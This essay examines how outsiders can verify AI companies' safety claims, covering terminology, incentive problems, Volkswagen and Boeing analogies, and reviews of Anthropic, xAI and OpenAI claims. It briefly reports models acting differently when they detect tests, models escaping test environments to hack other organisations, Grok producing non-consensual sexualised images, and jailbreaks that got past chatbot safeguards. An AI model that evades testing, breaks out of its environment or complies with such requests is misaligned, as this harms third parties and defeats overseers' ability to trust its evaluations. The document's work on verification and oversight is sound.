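# Independent verification of AI providers' safety claims

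## What a safety claim is and who can check it

The companies that build the most capable AI models also make most of the public statements about how safe those models are. Before a release, a company tests its model for dangerous abilities, compares the results with limits it chose itself, and publishes a conclusion, usually in a document called a system card. Customers, governments and the public rely on that conclusion, but few of them could repeat the work behind it. Independent verification means checking such statements against evidence that does not depend on the company's word. Outsiders routinely do this for company accounts, food and household products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, says that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these.

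A safety claim is a statement that a model, a safeguard or a company practice meets a specified safety condition. Some are promises about conduct, such as a promise to test every model before release, and others describe a particular model.

### One claim, taken apart

A provider might claim that "this model is below our danger threshold for cyberattacks". Google made a similar claim when it disclosed that its model Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the company's cyber "alert threshold" but not its Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a site that tracks company documents. Such a claim depends on several decisions, even though it reads like a measurement, and an outsider has to know each decision before checking the claim.

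The phrase "this model" in a safety claim can be ambiguous, because one name can cover several versions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version under the same name completed it in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If a company had set its safety threshold at success in half of all attempts, the earlier version would have fallen below it and the newer one above it. The date of a claim also matters, because capability estimates can change within months. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February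 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The choice of tests can have just as large an effect on how capable a model appears, even when every result quoted is accurate. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on three sets of hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 small, well-defined challenges at least once. On a harder set, which uses real software and hardware, it succeeded 63% of the time on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, and it solved none in the top tier.

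A test's result also depends on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, evaluators' term for bringing out the most that a model can do. AISI plots its results against the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used by the model, with budgets of up to 100 million per attempt. The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a tester who stops after three tries has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success, and could honestly report that the model failed.

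An auditor should also ask whether the safeguards were on during testing. A company can test the model as customers receive it, with its refusals and filters working, or a version with few of these protections. Brundage and colleagues list both among the kinds of access that an auditor may need. They include the less protected version because refusals distort tests of ability. A model that refuses to write an attack program scores the same zero as a model that cannot write one. So if the safeguards were on, "below our threshold" is largely a claim about the safeguards, and it no longer holds once somebody finds a way around them.

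Providers write these thresholds themselves. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company assessed cyber risk by studying several high-impact attacks, working with specialists to estimate what each step had cost, and asking how far AI could reduce those costs. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels that September, and in April 2026 it added a new kind of level called "tracked". The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an "emerging industry consensus" on core cyber thresholds, but that consensus comes from discussions among the forum's own member firms.

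A test score does not by itself show that a model is safe. A safety threshold might concern the cost of a serious attack, while a cyber range measures how many steps a model completes, so somebody has to argue from one to the other. That argument can err in either direction. AISI points out that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models aren't penalized for setting off alerts, so a model that completes a range might still fail against a well-defended company. A low score, on the other hand, may only mean that the tester gave up early.

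Spelled out, the claim might read like this invented example: "In August we gave version 2 of the model, with its safeguards off, ten attempts at a 32-step range, at 100 million tokens each. It never got past step 16. Our threshold is halving the cost of a major attack, and for the following reasons we think the model falls short of that." An outsider could at least begin to check a claim this specific.

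### Where the idea of verifiable claims came from

The call for AI developers to make claims that outsiders can test became a programme in April 2020 with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). The report grew out of a 2019 workshop and had dozens of authors, including staff of OpenAI and Google. By then more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published ethical principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued that these principles were not binding and that outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. It compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe rather than the aircraft maker's publicity.

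*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and argument. This is looser than verification in computer science, which often means mathematical proof, but it still excludes a good deal. The report's examples of what developers say include "The cloud services on which our AI systems run are secure" and a general promise to act in line with society's interests. An inspector could start checking the first, but it is hard to see what would refute the second.

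The 2020 paper borrows a scheme called Claims, Arguments and Evidence from nuclear, aviation and defence engineering. The claim is the assertion, the evidence is whatever supports it (test results, design documents, past experience), and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers are supposed to write the argument down. In a one-line statement like the cyber example, the argument is the weakest part, because a company may publish the claim and some of the scores but leave readers to guess at the reasoning that connects them.

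The report proposed ten mechanisms for making claims easier to check. Four concerned institutions: outside auditing, exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker, rewards for people who find flaws, and sharing information about incidents. Three concerned software, including audit trails that record how a developer built and used a system. The other three concerned hardware and computing power, including secure chips and precise measurement of the computation a project uses. On auditing, the report recommended only a task force to study how to conduct audits and who should pay for them. It also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

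The idea later reached the US government. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the federal agency for telecommunications and information policy, put the burden on those who release AI systems to prove that the systems perform as claimed. Practice moved more slowly. Miles Brundage, the lead author in 2020, also led the 2026 proposal, in which he and his colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. They found that outside testing at the end of 2025 was growing but voluntary, and that most evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary user.

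### Attestation, verification, evaluation, audit, certification

People use these words loosely, sometimes interchangeably, and a company can gain from the confusion because "independently evaluated" sounds a lot like "independently certified". Other industries settled their vocabulary long ago. The reference work is *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), from the two main international standards bodies. Conformity assessment is the general term for demonstrating that something meets stated requirements.

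*Attestation*, in that vocabulary, means issuing a statement that something has been shown to meet the requirements. A review of the evidence and a decision come first. A *provider attestation*, in debates about AI, is a weaker thing: the provider's own statement that a claim is true, offered in place of evidence that others can check. There may have been a careful review behind it, but the reader has to take that on trust. (Chip engineers use "remote attestation" for something unrelated, a signed record that a chip produces of the software it is running.)

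*Verification* is checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms the truth of claims about past events or existing results, from *validation*, which confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. For example, "The model never got past step 16 in August" can be verified, while "The model will be safe to sell" can at most be validated. Most safety claims contain some of each, and people can easily mistake a check of the verifiable part for a check of the whole claim.

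*Evaluation* is a broader term. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An evaluation does not require a prior claim. Irregular's percentages come from an evaluation, and they become part of a verification when somebody compares them with what the provider has said.

An *audit* checks something against requirements that the auditor must have before starting. It can cover a product, a process or a management system, so it can examine whether a company followed its own safety policy as well as how a model behaves. In the frontier AI audit described in the 2026 proposal, auditors verify the company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards, relying on secure access to non-public information.

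*Certification* is attestation by a third party, in which an independent body examines the object and states that it meets criteria fixed in advance. NTIA saw a possible role for voluntary certification of AI systems, since buyers could use it to compare products. It was warier of compulsory certification before release, which might protect large established companies from new competitors. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not in itself give any legal guarantee, and they treat repeated checking, or surveillance, as the way to keep the statement valid. Without surveillance, an AI certificate would soon be of little use, given how much one new version of Mythos Preview changed AISI's results.

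### First, second and third parties

The same standard sorts checks by who performs them.

| Party | Who it is | Example in AI | Name for its attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The provider of the thing under assessment, or someone acting for the provider and under its control | A company's own safety team | Declaration |
| Second | Someone with a user's interest in the thing | A bank choosing a model; a regulator protecting the public | None |
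| Third | Someone independent of the provider and with no user's interest | An outside evaluator | Certification |

An assessor's category depends on who controls its work, so a consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its direction counts as a first party, even if the consultant belongs to a separate company. ISO/IEC classify regulators who protect consumers and the public as second parties, because they represent users, whereas Brundage and colleagues count testing by government institutes such as AISI as third-party assessment. The choice of label matters little as long as "third party" doesn't mean a private firm in one sentence and a state agency in the next.

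Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the *provider* is the company that develops a model and places it on the market. The *AI Office*, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. Providers can use the *Code of Practice*, a voluntary EU code of July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the Act. In ISO/IEC's terms, the provider is a first party and the AI Office a second party.

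### Judging in one's own cause

The preference for outside checks reflects an old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa* (no one should be judge in their own cause). A version of it appears in the Roman law code of the emperor Justinian. The leading English case dates from 1610. London's College of Physicians had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence. Sir Edward Coke, the chief justice, held that the college's censors could not be "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. According to the passage that Legal Helpdesk Lawyers reproduce, the censors were parties because they took half of the fine.

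In 1651, Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons why people should not judge their own cases. First, we presume that people act for their own benefit, so their judgments of themselves are unreliable. Second, if one side may judge the case, fairness gives the other side an equal right to do so, even if the first side is perfectly honest. Both reasons apply to a company that judges the safety of its own product. The people whom the product could harm also have a stake, so the company has no more right than they do to decide alone.

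Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth". He points out that American public law routinely breaks it. Legislators set their own salaries, judges rule on the limits of their own power, and agencies write rules, prosecute under them and decide the cases. Sometimes no impartial judge is available. In other cases, using an impartial judge would sacrifice too much, for instance because the interested party knows far more about the subject. Vermeule also argues that a risk of self-dealing does not by itself show that somebody else should decide, because there may be other safeguards, which he calls substitute protections. For example, the US Constitution lets each house of Congress expel its own members, but guards against abuse by requiring a two-thirds vote.

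Vermeule's objection concerns constitutions, but it helps separate two principles that are easily confused in the case of AI. The strong principle is that the provider may not judge the safety of its own model. This would discard the judgement of the people who trained the model and know it best, and leave the whole task to outsiders, who, as Brundage and colleagues observe, often lack the access they need to assess the risks. Hardly anyone defends this principle, and the 2026 proposal presents auditing as a complement to companies' internal safety work. The weaker principle is that the provider may not be the *only* judge. The provider still tests its model, reaches a verdict and is responsible for it, but the verdict is not final, and someone outside the provider's control can examine the evidence and reach a different conclusion.

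Independent verification involves the weaker principle, and Vermeule's questions apply to it too. A second judge costs money, takes time, and needs to see things that companies prefer to keep secret. Whether a second judge is worthwhile despite these drawbacks depends on how far a provider's own verdict is likely to go wrong.

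## Why a provider should not be the only judge of its own safety

A provider's verdict on its own model can go wrong even if nobody at the company lies. The argument for a second judge rests on five premises:

1. The provider knows more about the model than anyone outside.
2. The provider gains from a favourable finding.
3. The provider chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides when to stop.
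4. Readers of the provider's report cannot detect errors in it or notice missing results.
5. Much of the harm from a wrong verdict falls on other people.

None of these conditions alone would make a provider's safety report uninformative. Surgeons also know more than their patients, and shopkeepers gain from praising their goods. Together, though, the conditions mean that a provider could easily publish a reassuring report whether or not its model was safe, so the report gives readers little reason to change their minds.

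### What the provider knows

The companies that build leading AI models employ most of the people and own most of the machines needed to test them. In the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) reports that the private sector has nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. Providers also hold the training records, unreleased versions and failed test runs, and they employ the staff who remember why somebody changed a setting.

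On many technical questions, the provider is the best judge available of its model's safety, and it should keep testing. But if hardly anyone else knows the model, few outsiders can catch the provider's mistakes.

Checking a piece of work also takes less knowledge than doing it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and objected, among other things, that a staff survey had few respondents, slanted framing and answer options that were too coarse. Any competent pollster could have raised these objections after seeing the questionnaire, which Anthropic had not published.

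Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that METR, other specialist evaluators and the large audit firms already have much of the relevant expertise, but that a system is still needed to require and reward its use. Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, and so has a stake in that conclusion.

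### What the provider gains

A company that finds its own model dangerous may have to build new safeguards or delay a release while its competitors carry on. Under Anthropic's old safety policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy.

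Defenders of self-assessment can answer that pursuing this gain is short-sighted. A company whose model contributes to a disaster will lose customers and face lawsuits, so a company that thinks ahead wants to know the truth about its models. This is a good answer where the danger is obvious, but commercial interest can more easily influence a company's judgment when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its models had clearly approached its danger thresholds, but that its staff could not tell whether the models had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and attributed it to the immature science of evaluation.

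Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was in doubt, which counts in its favour. A company with the same doubt but under more financial pressure might choose the weaker safeguards, and its published conclusion could sound just as confident.

### What the provider chooses

Suppose a company requires a model to pass a safety test before release. The model's answers vary from run to run, and it passes only 20% of the time. A single run will probably fail, but an evaluator who runs the test ten times has about an 89% chance of getting at least one pass to report, since the chance that all ten runs fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

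| Number of runs | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

The company could then truthfully write that the model passed, but this would be weak evidence that the model is sound. Suppose a reader thinks the model is equally likely to be this poor one or a sound one that passes 95% of the time. If the company ran the test once and the model passed, the reader should put the chance that the model is sound at 83%. If the company ran it ten times and reported only that the model had passed, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% the reader started with.

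The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If one fixed flaw made the model fail every time, repeating the test wouldn't help the company. But the company can also change the prompts, the grading method, the software around the model or the version of the model, and each change gives it another chance to pass. In a test of hacking ability, where failure is the reassuring result, stopping early has the same effect as retrying.

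Engineers often have good reasons to rerun a test, since test software breaks and a strange result may be a bug. But people look harder for bugs behind results they dislike, so engineers are more likely to recheck an alarming score than a reassuring one. Over many tests, this habit biases the published results toward reassuring scores, even though each rerun was defensible. A company can correct much of this bias by fixing the number of runs in advance or by publishing the full count, such as "one pass in ten."

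### What readers cannot see

Readers could correct for selection if they knew about it, but Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Publishing more would help, but they don't think it can solve the problem, because some details are legitimately confidential and others take an expert to interpret.

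Outsiders can test a released product. In spring 2026 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots, according to its report *Artificial Intelligence*. Such tests are valuable, but they come after release and cover only what an ordinary customer can access. They can't cover a model that a company uses only internally, or the reasoning behind a decision to release. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. Freedman and Hadfield argue that if either company had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required their disclosure.

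### Who bears the harm

Outsiders have reason to object to a provider being the only judge of its model's safety, because a dangerous model can hurt people who never bought it or agreed to any terms of use. Brundage and colleagues describe users, insurers, investors and policymakers as bearing risks that they have little ability to scrutinise or contest.

The usual answer is legal liability, which gives a company a reason to be careful by making it pay for harm to others, but only if the harm is traced to it. If hiding a fault would save a company $1 billion and discovery would cost it $15 billion, for example, the company could expect to save money by hiding the fault whenever the chance of discovery was below about 7%. An outside check makes liability more effective by raising that chance. Even then, a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and the harms that worry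 AI regulators most could exceed that amount.

### Volkswagen

A manufacturer that knows exactly how a test works can cheat on it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. US law requires carmakers to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles meet emission standards, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, published by California's air regulator, CARB. Volkswagen's cars met the standards in the laboratory because the company had installed software that detected tests and turned on the full emission controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

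The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the vehicle's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These readings closely matched the official test procedure, so repeating that procedure would never have exposed the fraud. It came to light because a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to study three diesel vehicles, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Their road results didn't match their laboratory results.

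The regulators followed up, and Volkswagen denied the allegations for more than a year before admitting them in September 2015, according to EHS Today's *EPA*. In June 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over its 2-litre diesels, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. The threat of such a penalty had not stopped the scheme, and the penalty became possible only after someone outside the company took a kind of measurement that Volkswagen had not planned for.

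AI evaluators face a related problem even when nobody commits fraud. A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness could be weakening the company's assessment of the model's behaviour. METR also noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

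### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had an outside judge, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But Good Morning America reported that the FAA delegated part of the certification work to manufacturers, including Boeing, under a programme that Congress had mandated.

Boeing's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot, but Boeing did not classify it as safety-critical. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee concluded that the company did this to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and additional pilot training, according to a passage that Good Morning America quoted. They also found that Boeing had withheld from the FAA internal test data in which a test pilot found a "catastrophic" result, ASIS International reported.

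Engineers and test pilots at Boeing raised concerns about the system, but the company never fixed the problems, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*. Outsiders learned of the fault from two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A House committee then spent 18 months reconstructing what had happened, and its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe".

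The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and the head of the FAA had earlier rejected the view that the certification system was broken. Even so, the findings suggest that adding a second judge may not be enough. The FAA relied on Boeing for information and part of the work. Its managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", as the committee put it (quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020). A regulator in that position is likely to repeat the manufacturer's mistakes.

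### AI safety claims that outsiders contradicted

The best-documented AI case is the staff survey that METR criticised. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

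METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes flaws in the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who thought the chance was 1% and 45% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then wrote that "None of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from its correspondence with Anthropic, and readers of the published report had no way to know it.

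Like the engineer who checks only the alarming results, Anthropic did not follow up with employees who had given the reassuring answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five employees it did follow up with, though METR saw only summaries of the exchanges. METR judged that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish the conclusion, but that the conclusion was right. It agreed largely because of other evidence, which included its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it.

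The second case is xAI's chatbot Grok. In January 2026, the social media company X announced curbs on Grok after a worldwide outcry over sexualised images it had made of real people without their consent. Nine reporters then tested it, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. The full account, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reports that Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests and, in a second round later that month, with 29 of 43. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

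Reuters describes the main curb X announced as a block on sexualised images in Grok's public posts on X, and its reporters confirmed that the flood of such posts had ended. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a newsletter article, describes a broader curb, a worldwide block on altered images of real people in revealing clothing. The reporters' results contradict only the broader claim. xAI did not say which description was correct, and answered detailed questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies". The test was small, but a refusal rate of 18% in the first round is too low to put down to chance. Such pictures are also a clear example of harm to someone other than the customer, in this case the person pictured.

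The third case is weaker. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and billed it as advancing the "frontier of AI safety" (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*, the Guardian). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, gave GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o, the same 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's, according to Futurism.

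A gap of 11 answers in 120 is small. If the two models were equally prone to harmful answers, and the two sets of answers were independent samples, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The CCDH, a campaign group with its own interests, also chose the prompts and judged the answers. Still, 63 harmful answers out of 120 is a poor result whatever the older model did. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect improvements it had made in early October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that these improvements cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, but that figure again comes from the company itself.

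### A standard that its author can change

Checking a safety claim against a threshold is less useful if the provider making the claim can change the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first document of its kind from an AI company. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

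On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a version without the commitment to pause. It said that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also turned some of its old obligations, including protecting its models against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments".

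Under the old policy, Anthropic's next threshold for automated AI research was a model that could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks. Williams and Freund report that the new policy drops this threshold. It keeps only a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The threshold that the 16 employees had considered in the staff survey was no longer in force by the time METR published its review of the survey.

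In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, gave its reasons and kept its existing safeguards. The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They concluded that dropping the promise was more honest than keeping one Anthropic would not follow, and they welcomed the regular risk reports that came with the new policy. But they pointed out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that independent review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

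A policy for a fast-moving technology has to change, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July. But people who had relied on Anthropic's 2023 promise had no say when the company withdrew it. A company can truthfully say "this model meets our safety policy" even after weakening that policy, so readers need to know which version the company means.

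### The case for self-assessment

Outside checks have drawbacks too. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) collected businesses' objections to compulsory audits: auditors did not yet have accepted standards to apply, audits might expose intellectual property, and each audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars by the US Chamber of Commerce's estimate. That would be a serious expense for a small firm, but less than a thousandth of a $1 billion annual AI research budget. A deep examination of a leading model could cost far more, however.

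The delay caused by outside review is a harder objection to dismiss. METR began its official review of the February risk report on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered. If thorough outside reviews took two months and were required before every release, companies would either delay releases or give reviewers an unfinished version of the model.

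Giving more outsiders deep access also increases the risk of a leak. Evaluators sometimes need versions of a model with few safeguards, which are the versions a criminal would most want to steal. Anthropic has proposed requiring evaluators with such access to maintain security in proportion to the damage a theft could cause, which would make outside checks safer but more expensive.

Perhaps the best evidence in the companies' favour is that they have repeatedly published bad news about themselves. In 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on sabotage risk with two critical reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, and said it largely agreed with both. The blogger thezvi, who had begun as a sceptic, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 risk report revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He considered this a moderately good sign, "if we presume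 they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

Voluntary disclosure is hard to rely on because readers can't tell whether it is complete. If a company admits to three problems, readers may reasonably think better of its honesty, but they still can't tell whether there was a fourth. A disproportionate share of the disclosures also comes from Anthropic, so the record is weak evidence about companies that publish less.

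### Who holds which view

Few people now defend self-assessment as the only check, though many did recently. In comments to NTIA, the Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large American companies, wanted industry to assess itself, and OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough for matters such as testing before release. NTIA disagreed and supported mandatory independent evaluation where the risks warrant it.

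Anthropic relies heavily on assessing itself, but in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "Self-assessment is not enough." It asked for a law requiring the largest developers to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models and publish its disagreements. Anthropic conceded that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and it warned that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

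OpenAI also accepts outside auditors but would let developers hire their own, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom says Google DeepMind has come to accept outside verification too, but the evidence is thinner. Owen Larter, the company's head of frontier policy, called on a podcast for standards that draw on expertise beyond any single company. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, says third-party assessments can complement the work of internal teams.

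Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Doubts remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. An evaluator that depends on the provider for fees or access may share some of the provider's reasons to be lenient.

### How far the argument goes

The five premises justify giving a provider's favourable verdict less weight than the same verdict from someone who saw the same evidence but had no stake in the result. They don't show that the provider's verdict is false. Anthropic was apparently right about Opus 4.6 despite the flaws in its survey, and a company with every incentive to cut corners may still have built a safe model.

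The case for outside verification is strongest when the evidence is private and the possible harm falls on third parties, as with a model that a company uses internally to speed up its own research. It is much weaker for claims that any customer can quickly test. A company's unfavourable findings about its own product also deserve more trust than its favourable ones, since it has little to gain from inventing problems.

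The argument also does not settle who the second judge should be. A government agency, a licensed private firm and a university laboratory would each have its own interests and blind spots, and the FAA's experience with Boeing shows that a judge can add little when it depends on the company for its facts. Even a well-chosen judge cannot verify a claim as vague as "advancing the frontier of AI safety".

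## What makes a safety claim checkable

A safety claim is checkable if someone other than the company making it can obtain evidence that would look different if the claim were false. This depends on how the claim is worded and whether the evidence is still available. "Our model is responsible" is too vague to check. "Our model failed all ten attempts at this cyber range in August" is specific enough, but outsiders can't check it if the company has deleted the logs and retired the model.

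Publishing information is only part of what makes a safety claim checkable. A company could publish 200 pages about a model and leave out the failed tests, or publish very little but let a qualified evaluator verify its claims in confidence against its full records. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, recommends sharing different amounts of information with different readers. The public should get enough to understand a result, while governments and other trusted bodies may see more sensitive details. The developer may need to know every weakness the evaluators found.

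Reproducibility means getting the same result again. It helps rule out flukes and clerical errors, but repeating a flawed test doesn't fix the flaw. Volkswagen's diesels, for example, would have passed the official laboratory test however many times it was repeated. Conversely, nobody can rerun a past event, such as a pause in training, but an outsider can still verify it from dated records.

### Five conditions

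Government evaluators already agree on much of what a good test report contains. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members think that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. Applying these principles to a company's safety claim gives five conditions for the claim to be checkable.

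A checkable claim has to be about a fixed version of the model, since one name can cover several versions, as with Claude Mythos Preview. ISED asks evaluators to report the version and any settings that could change the result, such as the instructions a model receives before a user's first message. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Anyone who repeated AISI's test on the public version would be testing a model with different safeguards.

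The company also has to set its threshold before the test, so that it can't choose one to suit the score. Even a threshold set in advance can be vague. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a top level of cyber capability called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" target must be, so two honest assessors could disagree.

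Readers need a stated method to know how many attempts the model had, on what budget, and who or what graded the answers. If a second AI model did the grading, ISED wants evaluators to disclose its version, its instructions and how far people checked its work. Readers also need the method to judge whether a test measures what it appears to measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination, so it built a second version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Evaluators can describe a method without publishing every question, and contamination is a good reason to keep many of the questions secret.

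Records let outsiders settle disputes about what happened. Thesis9 reports that AISI gave GPT-6 Astra twelve attempts at its hardest cyber range but counted only eleven, because an unrelated infrastructure fault had cut one short. There is no reason to doubt this, but a dishonest tester could use the same explanation to drop an unwelcome run. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether the fault was real.

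Finally, a claim is checkable only if someone can say in advance which result would count against it. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim meets the condition because it would be false if the same jailbreaks worked just as often on Astra as on Sol.

### From test scores to judgements

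In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI explained why it thought GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release. The ExploitBench score is among its easiest claims to check, because anyone with the model, the tasks and the scoring rules could rerun the test. But even a simple score needs a margin of error. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% on the same questions may be no better.

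Claims about safeguards are harder to check because the result depends on which attacks the tester tries. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose those jailbreaks, and a different set could give a lower figure. The company also retests jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which shows that those attacks are still blocked but reveals little about new ones.

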